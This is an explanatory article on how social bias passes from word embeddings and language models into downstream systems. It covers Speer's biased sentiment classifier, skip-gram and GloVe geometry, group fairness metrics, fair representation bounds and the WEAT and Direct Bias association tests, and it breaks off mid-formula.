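# How bias carries from pre-trained embeddings and language models into downstream decisions

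## Pipelines, embeddings and how a bias enters them

Most software that handles human language is a pipeline, a chain of components in which one model's output or weights feed the next, ending in a decision or an answer. The early, or upstream, part is usually a model pre-trained on large amounts of text, without human labels, to predict words from their context. The later, or downstream, part is a system for a particular task, such as sorting job applications or flagging abusive comments, and often a different organisation builds it.

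A model that learns to predict text also picks up the associations people make in writing between social groups and occupations, traits or feelings. These associations can reach the decisions made at the end of the pipeline, even though nobody there intended it. In this literature, bias broadly means a systematic difference in how a component represents or treats social groups, though individual studies define it more narrowly. Bias transfer occurs when a pre-trained model's bias carries over into the behaviour of a system adapted from it.

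### Speer's sentiment classifier

Robyn Speer demonstrated the effect in *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017), a tutorial on the blog of ConceptNet, a knowledge graph Speer helped develop. Speer built a sentiment classifier, a program that rates text as positive or negative, and made the most ordinary choice at each step.

The upstream part was GloVe, a set of word vectors that Stanford researchers had trained on 42 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web pages. It represents each of about 1.9 million words as a list of 300 numbers. Speer built the task data from a public lexicon of positive and negative English words, looking up each word's vector and labelling it 1 or −1. Speer then trained a logistic regression on 90 per cent of these examples. The model multiplies each of the 300 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the word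 is positive. It classified 95 per cent of the held-out words correctly.

A word's score is the logarithm of its probability of being positive minus the logarithm of its probability of being negative, so zero means undecided. "Low-cost" scores 9.2 and "totalitarian" −10.9. A sentence's score is the average over its words. Speer tried some sentences that express no opinion at all:

| Sentence | Score |
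|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The labels are for words like "easygoing" and "bellicose", and none of them is about Mexican food or people called Shaniqua. Averaging makes the differences look smaller than they are. The sentences about Emily and Shaniqua have four words each and share three, so the gap of 2.7 between the sentences implies a gap of about 10.8 between the two names. For comparison, the gap between "world-famous" and "undecided" is 9.7 in the same units.

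Seven sentences are weak evidence, so Speer scored four lists of given names: predominantly white and predominantly black American names, both adapted from a 2017 article in *Science* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, along with Hispanic names and Muslim names from Arabic or Urdu. For GloVe, the F-value, which is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, was 13.0. If the groups did not differ, a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in eight million tries. Group membership accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the scores.

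Speer then changed the vectors but kept the same lexicon, type of classifier and names. With word2vec vectors, which Google had trained on news articles, the F-value rose to 15.6. With ConceptNet's own Numberbatch vectors, whose makers had included a step to remove some prejudiced associations, it fell to 3.8, and accuracy on the sentiment words rose to 97.5 per cent. This swap is the most informative part of the tutorial because only the vectors changed, so they must account for the change in disparity. It is weaker evidence for Speer's conclusion that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because Numberbatch differs from GloVe in more than the debiasing step and the accuracy figure covers a single easy task. The disparity also did not vanish with Numberbatch, since an F-value of 3.8 would arise by chance only about once in 85 tries.

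### From co-occurrence to geometry

An embedding is a vector that represents a word, sentence or document, learned so that texts with similar uses have vectors that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

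How the vectors come to lie where they do is easiest to see in skip-gram, a training method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). The program moves through the text word by word and, at each position, predicts the words shortly before and after the current one. Nearer neighbours count for more, because the program samples them more often. Every word has two vectors, one for its role as the current word (w) and one for its role as a neighbour (c), and the model computes the probability of a neighbour as

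p(c | w) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w · c′)

where the sum runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the neighbours that really occur as probable as possible.

With a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words or more, that sum is too expensive to compute at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with negative sampling. For each real pair from the text the program draws k random words n as false neighbours, and it trains the vectors to tell the real pair from the false ones by maximising

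log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · n)

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Between 2 and 20 false neighbours suffice, fewer for large corpora.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this procedure settles. Each time a pair occurs in the text, training pushes its dot product up. Each time the same pair turns up as a random false one, training pushes it down. The two pressures balance when exp(w · c) equals the number of real occurrences divided by the number of false ones, which gives

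w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than chance would predict.

An invented example shows how the geometry of an embedding records which words appear next to a group's names. Suppose a corpus yields a million word pairs, of which 1,000 include a certain given name and 2,000 have "arrested" as the neighbour. By chance, the two would be paired twice. If k is 5, the program will also draw about ten false pairs of the name with "arrested". If the newspapers in the corpus put them together 20 times, the ratio is 20 to 10 and the dot product settles at log 2, or 0.69. For a name that appears with "arrested" only at the chance rate, the ratio is 2 to 10 and the dot product is −1.61.

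The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit each pair independently. A few hundred dimensions are too few, so training fits frequent pairs better than rare ones. Words with similar sets of neighbours tend to end up with similar vectors, although Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that they must. Simulations in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) support this idea. Skip-gram captured second-order co-occurrence, in which two words share neighbours without appearing together, while plain PMI did not. A name's vector can therefore move closer to an insult's even if the two never appear together, as long as the name shares neighbours with words that do appear beside the insult.

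GloVe reaches a similar result by a different method. Stanford NLP Group's *GloVe* page explains that the program first counts how often words occur together across the whole corpus, then fits vectors whose dot products equal the logarithm of the words' co-occurrence probability. This explains Speer's scores. The logistic regression finds the direction in the 300-dimensional space that best separates positive words from negative ones. Every other word, including names and cuisines, also has a position along that direction, and the classifier uses that position as the word's sentiment.

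### Language models and text embedders

GloVe and skip-gram vectors are static, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) distinguishes skip-gram, which represents word types, from later models such as BERT, which represent word tokens, meaning each occurrence of a word in context. Static vectors are still in use. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released new ones in *A New Pair of GloVes*, and they describe such vectors as still useful where data or computing power is limited and where people need to interpret the model.

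Contextual vectors come from language models, which differ in what they predict. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to recover a random 15 per cent of the tokens in each text from the words on both sides. GPT models predict each word from only the words to its left, which also lets them generate text. Both kinds of model store associations in the weights of a large network rather than in a fixed table where a name can be looked up. Devlin and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such a model downstream. A developer can feed its vectors into a separate task model, as Speer did with GloVe, or fine-tune it by continuing the training on task data so that all the weights change. Large language models have since made a third way common, prompt adaptation, in which instructions or examples in the input fit the model to the task without changing its weights.

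Text embedders turn a whole passage into one vector, mainly for search and ranking. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) describes a typical form of the contrastive training used to build them, in this case for Google's model. Each training example consists of a query, a text that matches it and sometimes a "hard negative", a text that does not match. Training raises the cosine similarity between the query and its match relative to the hard negative and to the matches of other queries in the same batch. Few developers train an embedder from scratch. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), which covers 24 embedders, reports that most start from a BERT-like model, which goes through contrastive training on loosely paired text and then fine-tuning on labelled data. Another group starts from a large language model. An embedder can therefore inherit associations from the underlying language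 model and acquire new ones from the training pairs, because whoever assembles the pairs decides which texts count as alike.

### Where a bias can enter

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Case Study on Natural Language Processing* counts every step from collecting data to making decisions as part of the pipeline, and identifies possible sources of bias throughout. The accompanying lecture by Nakeshimana, *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning*, lists the text corpus, the embedding, the task data and the thresholds that turn scores into decisions as possible sources.

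The corpus matters because writers treat groups differently, and marginalised groups appear more often in hostile text. A classifier may therefore label "I am Mexican" toxic and "I am American" harmless. Choosing a respectable source does not prevent bias, as the result for Google's news vectors shows. Ordinary engineering decisions also determine whose descriptions carry the most weight. Carlson and colleagues included two copies of a 1994–2010 newswire archive in one of their corpora to offset the growth of Wikipedia, and newswire made up about 74 per cent of that corpus.

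The embedding step adds more choices, including which words get a vector. The earlier GloVe vectors, built in 2014 from Wikipedia and newswire, had none for "latinx", "nonbinary" or "transwoman". Speer's code silently skips words without a vector, which removed 7 of the 160 names on the four lists.

Task data reflects the judgement of whoever labels it. The lexicon in the tutorial counts "ambitious" as positive and "audacious" as negative, which is a matter of taste. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, give task formulation, data filtering and the way developers evaluate results as further sources of bias. Task formulation is an obvious possible source in Speer's case, since a classifier with only two classes has to label every name good or bad. Speer tested this by adding 800 neutral words and a neutral class, and the outcome hardly changed.

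A threshold can enlarge or hide differences in the scores it is applied to. Suppose a company used Speer's scores to decide which customers' messages get a quick reply, and changed only the threshold, not the vectors or the classifier. With a threshold of 1, messages from Emily and Heather pass, while those from Yvette and Shaniqua fail. At 0 only Shaniqua's fail, and at −1 everyone's pass.

### Harms and measures

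Nakeshimana distinguishes bias, which is in the pipeline, from unfairness, which arises when the system interacts with society and causes harm. Talat and Blodgett use "representational harm" for cases where a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, as when a language model misgenders transgender people. Allocational harm (they write "allocative") occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a job, a loan or an audience. Moderation software can withhold an audience by disproportionately penalising posts in African American English. They also list poorer quality of service for some groups and psychological effects on users.

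The same association can do both kinds of damage. A negative score for "My name is Shaniqua" is demeaning even if nothing depends on it. Speer had first noticed the problem in an experiment with restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower sentiment scores for no good reason. If a website ranked restaurants by such scores, their owners would lose customers. This second harm occurs only when word vectors are used to make a decision. Formal definitions of fairness mostly compare decisions between groups, so they are hard to apply to the vectors themselves.

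For this reason researchers measure bias at two places. An intrinsic measure tests the embedding or pre-trained model itself, before it is used for any task. The Word Embedding Association Test of Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, for example, checks whether the vectors of white-sounding names are closer to those of pleasant words than the vectors of black-sounding names are. An extrinsic measure tests the output of a task system. Talat and Blodgett's example is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender or race of the person mentioned. A sentiment system should give both sentences in a pair the same score. Speer's F-value falls between the two kinds of measure because it uses the output of a trained classifier, but on bare names that no real application would need to score. Sweeney and Najafian later built a metric for embeddings, Relative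 Negative Sentiment Bias, in much the same way.

A developer could run an intrinsic measure once and warn everyone who builds on the model, but the warning is useful only if the measure predicts what happens downstream. Talat and Blodgett report that measures on internal representations often do not correlate with measures on the finished technology.

### Pipelines in current use

Large language models can now do many of the jobs for which developers once trained separate classifiers, which raises the question of whether embeddings still matter. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared ten large language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best language model and the best embedder scored almost the same, 77.6 and 77.2 out of 100, but running the tests once cost about 154 US dollars with the language model and 11 cents with the embedder. Embedders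 led on classification, by 90.8 to 85.2, and the language model led on retrieval, by 64.5 to 56.0. The classification result somewhat overstates the embedders' advantage, because they could use a full set of labelled examples while the language models worked from instructions alone. El Assadi and colleagues consider this the choice practitioners actually face, and they recommend embedders for classification and for a first search, with a language model to reason over the shortlist.

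Speer's design is still in use, with better components. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) uses recent embedders to turn article abstracts into fixed vectors, which a classifier then uses to screen articles for medical reviews.

Search systems chain more components. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the usual order. An embedder turns the user's query into a vector, and a database retrieves a fixed number of stored passages whose vectors are nearest to it. A second model may re-rank this shortlist before a language model uses it to write the answer. Generating an answer from retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The size of the shortlist acts as a decision threshold, because a passage that the embedder ranks just below the cutoff never reaches the language model.

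## Why group fairness metrics do not fit embedding training

A group fairness metric compares groups on a rate computed from a system's decisions, such as the share of applicants it accepts. These metrics suit lenders, employers and courts, which accept some people and reject others. Training an embedding involves no such decisions, so most of the inputs for calculating the metrics are missing.

### Four metrics on one classifier

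Suppose a recruitment website uses a classifier to pick out surgeons from short biographies, and shows hospitals only the biographies that the classifier accepts. The website tests it on 100 women and 100 men whose occupations it knows, with these invented results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons accepted | 12 | 30 |
| Surgeons rejected | 8 | 10 |
| Others accepted | 4 | 10 |
| Others rejected | 76 | 50 |

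Let Ŷ be 1 if the classifier accepts a person and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if the person really is a surgeon, and let A be the person's group. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the same acceptance rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

The classifier accepts 16 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, so it fails by 24 percentage points.

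Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the truth into account. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate (TPR), which here is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier accepts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = man)

It accepts 12 of the 20 female surgeons (60 per cent) and 30 of the 40 male ones (75 per cent), a TPR gap of 15 points. Equalized odds requires this and also the same false positive rate, the share of non-surgeons whom the classifier accepts:

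P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = man)

These rates are 4 out of 80 for women (5 per cent) and 10 out of 60 for men (17 per cent), so the classifier fails both criteria.

Predictive parity, or equal precision, starts from the people accepted and asks how many of them are surgeons:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = woman) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = man)

The classifier accepts 16 women, of whom 12 are surgeons, and 40 men, of whom 30 are surgeons. Both shares are 75 per cent, so the classifier passes.

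It is no accident that one metric holds while the others fail. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links the rates within any group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the precision and p is the base rate, the share of the group that is truly positive. Here p is 20 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men. If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its precision was about equal for black and white defendants, but its error rates differed. Some difference was unavoidable because 51 per cent of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants.

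When base rates differ, demographic parity also forces a classifier to make errors. A perfect classifier would accept 20 women and 40 men, which violates demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that under demographic parity, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, or 10 per cent in this example.

### What the metrics need

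All four metrics need a decision and a group label for the person it affects. All except demographic parity also need a true label. Hardt and colleagues call such metrics "oblivious" because they depend only on these inputs, not on the features used to make the decision or on how the classifier works. An auditor can therefore test a lender without seeing its model.

Interpreting the formulas requires knowing which outcome is favourable, but the formulas do not specify this. A high false positive rate helps men on the recruitment website, because hospitals see some of them by mistake. With COMPAS, it harms the group concerned, because a positive result means "high risk". Equal opportunity is explicit about the favourable outcome, because Hardt and colleagues apply it to the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or getting a promotion.

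Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) contrast classifiers with embeddings in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A developer can directly observe whether a classifier's predictions or errors differ between groups, but bias in an embedding lies in the geometric relations between vectors.

### Applying the metrics to skip-gram

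Group fairness metrics do not fit skip-gram with negative sampling, even though a researcher could fill in their formulas. The model learns to tell real word pairs from false ones, and "real" could serve as the positive decision.

The first problem is that the model's decisions during training do not directly affect anyone. If it judges "Emily" and "nurse" to be a real pair, the program uses the result to adjust a few vectors slightly, then discards it. After training, developers keep the vectors and have no further use for the judgements about pairs.

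There is also no clear group label. A corpus involves the people who wrote it and the people it describes, but these are not the people a later system will judge. For example, the women who later send their biographies to the recruitment website may not appear in the corpus. Some words, such as "she", reveal the gender of someone in the text, but most do not.

In embedding training, the true label records only whether a word pair occurs in the corpus, whereas for a loan it records whether the borrower repaid. A corpus might contain "Emily" beside "nurse" but never "surgeon", and "James" beside "surgeon" but never "nurse". A model that separated real pairs from false ones without error would have a TPR of 100 per cent, a false positive rate of zero and a precision of 100 per cent for both names. It would also satisfy demographic parity, because the program draws the same number of false neighbours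 for every real one. With five false neighbours, the model would label one pair in six as real for each name. It would therefore pass all four metrics even though it had learned the stereotype completely.

Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage of equalized odds that a perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies it. That is reasonable when the label records what a person did, but if it records what people wrote, accuracy only means matching the text, including its prejudices.

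Finally, no outcome in embedding training is favourable, so "surgeon" is not a better neighbour than "nurse". Researchers can sort words into pleasant and unpleasant, as association tests do, but that judgement comes from their word lists and not from the training task.

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah make the same distinction in their survey, *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 metrics that met their criteria. One criterion was that researchers had applied the metric to a downstream task, and they did not count language modelling as one. Adding a task makes the group metrics usable, but the result then mixes bias from the embedding with bias from the task, as Schröder, Schulz and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. They therefore argue that researchers still need measures that apply to the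 vectors directly.

### Why zero association is not an obvious target

With no outcomes to compare, one could instead require that the vectors show no association between groups and other words. In the ideal Schröder and colleagues describe, every gender-neutral word is equally distant from "he" and "she". Talat and Blodgett list a similar ideal for the Word Embedding Association Test, in which there is no difference in relative similarity. But it is difficult to decide which words should be neutral.

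Some associations are part of a word's meaning. The vector for "mother", for example, should be closer to "she" than to "he". Other words are less clear, and Dwyer and colleagues give "beard" and "Alex" as examples. One well-known debiasing method trains a classifier on a hand-labelled sample of word vectors, then uses it to decide which words in the rest of the vocabulary should keep their gender associations. Dwyer and colleagues object that this is circular, because vectors biased enough to need correction are an unreliable basis for deciding which words need it.

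Other associations reflect facts. Dwyer and colleagues stress that the word usage recorded in a vector conveys facts as well as attitudes. Most nurses are women, so even careful, unprejudiced reporting would often use "woman" and "nurse" together. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, ask whether a vector for "woman" that lies closer to "nurse" than to "doctor" shows a biased representation or a faithful picture of a biased society. They leave the question open and study the effect on decisions instead.

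That effect varies with the task. A search engine for labour statistics could use the link between "nurse" and "woman" to find an article on women's wages for someone who asks about nurses' pay. A website that used the same vectors to rank applicants for nursing jobs might place men lower for no good reason. Dwyer and colleagues mention a recruitment tool that Amazon scrapped in 2018. The company had trained it on past CVs, mostly from men, and the tool had come to associate male-related words with technology jobs. The association may have been accurate for those CVs, but it was discriminatory to use it to choose between applicants.

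Similarly, Lechner and colleagues prove that a feature can make a classifier fairer or less fair by equalized odds, depending on which other features the classifier has. A simplified version of their example has three qualified and three unqualified people in each of two groups. With the original features, the most accurate classifier wrongly accepts one unqualified person from each group, so the false positive rates are equal. Adding a feature that exposes one of these mistakes makes the classifier more accurate, but the false positive rate is now zero in one group and one in three in the other. If both mistakes had been in the same group, correcting one would have narrowed the gap. Nobody can therefore label a feature fair or unfair by itself, and the same caution applies to a single association in an embedding.

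### Prediction error across groups

During pre-training, researchers can meaningfully compare groups in one way, by measuring a language model's prediction error separately on text by different groups of writers. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured this error for nine pre-trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using reasoning problems available in both Standard American English and African American English. The error measure was cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

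All nine models had a higher loss on the African American English versions, by about 0.56 nats on average, so the geometric mean probability they gave the correct next token was about 1.75 times as high in standard English. For tweets in African American English and their human rewrites in standard English, the typical ratio was 2.89.

A gap of this kind is a warning sign of poorer service quality, one of the harms that Talat and Blodgett list. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites poorer performance for speakers of non-standard dialects in tasks such as text classification, translation and question answering, and warns that this can lead to unequal wages as employers bring language models into the workplace. In a related test, Yang found that all eight instruction-tuned models were 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate on the African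 American English problems, whether or not they reasoned step by step.

Prediction error is still an unreliable guide to such losses. When Yang randomly deleted 15 per cent of the characters in the standard English problems, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by a factor of 2.06. The dialect raised perplexity by a factor of only 1.65 but lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while none of the character noise or translations Yang tried lowered accuracy by more than 1.23 points. Comparisons per token can also mislead. Translating the problems into Khmer cut perplexity to 0.38 times the English level, probably because tokenizers break Khmer into many small pieces that are easy to predict. The drop does not show that the models serve Khmer speakers better. This distortion should be small between the two English dialects, which differ by an average of only 0.07 tokens per word.

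More importantly, this measure concerns the people who write the text and does not show what the model has learned about the people the text describes. A low error can even be a bad sign for the people described, because a model that has absorbed a stereotype can more easily predict sentences that repeat it. A model could have exactly the same loss on two dialects and still associate one of them with crime.

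### A guarantee for every later decision

Fair representation learning is a more ambitious exception. It aims to learn a representation Z, such as a vector for each applicant, that limits how unfair any decision based on it can be. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to firms without knowing their goals. The publisher of a pre-trained model is in much the same position.

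The guarantee rests on the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. For any set S of possible values, one can compare the share of each group whose Z falls in S. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference that any choice of S can produce:

TV = max over S of |P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) − P(Z ∈ S | A = 1)|

A decision rule that sees only Z must accept some values and reject the rest. Let G be the set of values it accepts. Its demographic parity gap is then

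|P(Z ∈ G | A = 0) − P(Z ∈ G | A = 1)|

TV is a maximum over sets that include G, so the gap is at most TV. A randomized rule is a mixture of fixed rules, so its gap cannot exceed the largest gap among them. The bound therefore holds for every rule, including one designed to discriminate.

For example, suppose Z records only which of three types a biography belongs to, and the types cover 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the women and 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the men. The shares of women and men in any combination of types differ by at most 20 points, so no rule based on Z can have a larger gap. The surgeon classifier has a gap of 24 points, so it could not have come from this representation.

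*Provably Fair Representations* (2017) already contained a guarantee for any classifier that uses the representation. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) states the inequality in terms of total variation, and *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) defines a fair representation by a limit on total variation.

To put the bound into practice, Madras and colleagues train an adversary, a second model that tries to guess the group from Z, and they train the representation to defeat it. The guesser's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is

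½ [P(guess 0 | A = 0) + P(guess 1 | A = 1)] = ½ [1 + P(guess 0 | A = 0) − P(guess 0 | A = 1)]

The difference on the right is at most TV, and the best possible guesser reaches that maximum. If that guesser is right 50 per cent of the time, TV is zero and every rule satisfies demographic parity. A weak guesser's result is falsely reassuring because it makes TV look smaller than it is.

### Why the guarantee helps little here

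The bound applies to a distribution of people, each with a group and a vector. A table of word vectors has no such distribution until someone uses it to represent applicants or their documents. When models turn people's texts into vectors, the groups are often easy to tell apart. Yang trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of nine instruction-tuned models, and the classifiers identified the dialect in which a problem was written with at least 99 per cent accuracy. This puts TV at 0.98 or more, so the bound cannot rule out a gap of 98 points or more, though this does not show that any real system has such a gap.

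Training could reduce the distance by erasing signs of group membership, but *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves that when base rates differ, making the groups' representations more alike raises the minimum combined error. A general-purpose embedding would also lose distinctions that some tasks need.

A distance that is small in one population may be large in another. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any rule that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a population in which the rule badly violates demographic parity. Suppose a classifier at one hospital accepts 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. If another hospital's advertising reaches only men like the 30 accepted and women like the 70 rejected, the same rule applied to the same representation will accept every man and no woman there. Only a representation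 that gives everybody the same value prevents this, and it is useless because it cannot distinguish one person from another.

The construction is extreme, and not every change in the population matters. Lechner and colleagues also give the example of a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, where the designer's data had 10,000 and 20,000. A change in group sizes alone would not change the parity gap, because the metric compares one group's rate with the other's. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) proves the equivalent result for equalized odds. The danger comes from changes in who applies from each group.

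Metrics that use true labels present a further obstacle, even if the population stays fixed. Madras and colleagues derive a bound for equalized odds, but the designer needs the task's labels to use it, because it compares the groups separately among the truly positive and the truly negative. Lechner and colleagues show that one representation generally cannot guarantee equalized odds for every possible rule on two different tasks. Suppose the website wants to find both surgeons and Spanish speakers among the same 200 people, and the representation allows a perfect classifier for each. The guarantee would have to cover the surgeon classifier when someone uses it to select Spanish speakers, and vice versa. Both classifiers can satisfy equalized odds on both tasks only if women and men have equal base rates in each task, or if the positives in one task are exactly the negatives in the other.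 The base rates for surgeons are 20 and 40 per cent, so the guarantee is impossible here.

A single task is enough to show that no representation can guarantee predictive parity, meaning equal precision across groups. A decision rule can accept everyone under any representation, and its precision for each group is then that group's base rate. In the surgeon example, that would be 20 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men.

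These proofs concern guarantees that hold against any user, including a malicious one. An honest developer would not use a surgeon classifier to choose Spanish speakers, and the theorem also requires perfect accuracy on both tasks. Representations can therefore still help in practice, and Madras and colleagues report experiments in which theirs led to fair predictions on new tasks. Lechner and colleagues attribute positive results in this literature mainly to designers having access to the data on which they later judged fairness.

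Later work has not settled how much fair representation learning can achieve. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees on several group metrics for unknown tasks, and exact ones only where the metrics do not conflict. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) calls the approach "futile" where accuracy is the goal and the data do not change between training and use. It suggests that when the data do change, any benefit depends on what causes the bias in the training set. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) calculates how far violations of demographic parity and equalized odds can grow, provided that someone can bound how much the population changes. An employer who knows its applicants might be able to do that, but the publisher of a general-purpose embedding cannot, because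 when training ends nobody knows who will use the vectors, on whom or for what.

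## Measuring associations in embeddings and language models

The publisher of an embedding can examine which words lie close together in it without knowing how people will use it. Researchers list words for social groups and words for traits or occupations, then use a formula to turn the distances between them into a score. For language models, they usually compare the probabilities of words or sentences instead. The results of these intrinsic measures depend heavily on the choice of words and formula.

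### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT) from psychology, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Most people respond faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference as a sign of association. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced reaction times with cosine similarities.

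The test needs four word lists. X and Y hold target words, such as male and female names, and must be equally long. A and B hold attribute words, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets a score, which is its average cosine similarity to the words in A minus its average cosine similarity to the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

In this invented example, the career words are "salary" and "office" and the family words are "home" and "wedding". The vector for "John" has cosines of 0.28 and 0.24 with the career words, which average 0.26. Its cosines with the family words are 0.12 and 0.08, which average 0.10. The score is the difference between the two averages, 0.16.

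| Name | Average with career words | Average with family words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Paul | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Mike | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Amy | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Joan | 0.11 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Lisa | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.10 |

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. Here it is 0.30 − (−0.12) = 0.42. The effect size uses averages instead of sums, and divides by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores:

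d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The averages are 0.10 and −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.091, so d is 1.53. The highest possible value is 2, which occurs when all the words within each list have the same score, because the standard deviation is then half the difference between the two averages.

A permutation test checks how often an arbitrary division of the same words gives a higher statistic. There are 20 ways to divide six names into two lists of three. Swapping Mike and Amy raises the statistic to 0.46, and no other division exceeds 0.42, so the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. With eight names in each list, there are 12,870 divisions. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that the test is needed because a large effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors happen to be distributed. The test is one-sided, so a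 p-value close to 1 means that nearly every random division gives a higher statistic, which indicates a strong association in the opposite direction, not the absence of one.

Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe vectors from 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from earlier psychology studies, which prevented them from choosing words to suit the result. They found every association they tested, including these:

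| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

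They also tested names from a hiring experiment in which economists answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, the white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words than the black-sounding names were, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on which list of pleasant and unpleasant words they used.

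The human and GloVe effect sizes are not comparable, because the IAT measures variation between people while WEAT measures variation between words. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan compared WEAT to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to see how the writers differed. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the two word lists differ consistently, but not that many writers shared the attitude.

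A high score does not distinguish prejudice from fact. Caliskan and colleagues used a related test to score 50 occupation words for their association with women, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015.

### Direct Bias and the gender direction

WEAT covers only the words on its lists. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a direction in the vector space along which they could score any word. They took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some of the words have other uses, as in "man the station". They then used principal component analysis to find the single direction, g, that accounts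 for most of the variation in the differences.

A word's cosine with g measures its lean towards one gender. Direct Bias averages the size of this lean over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

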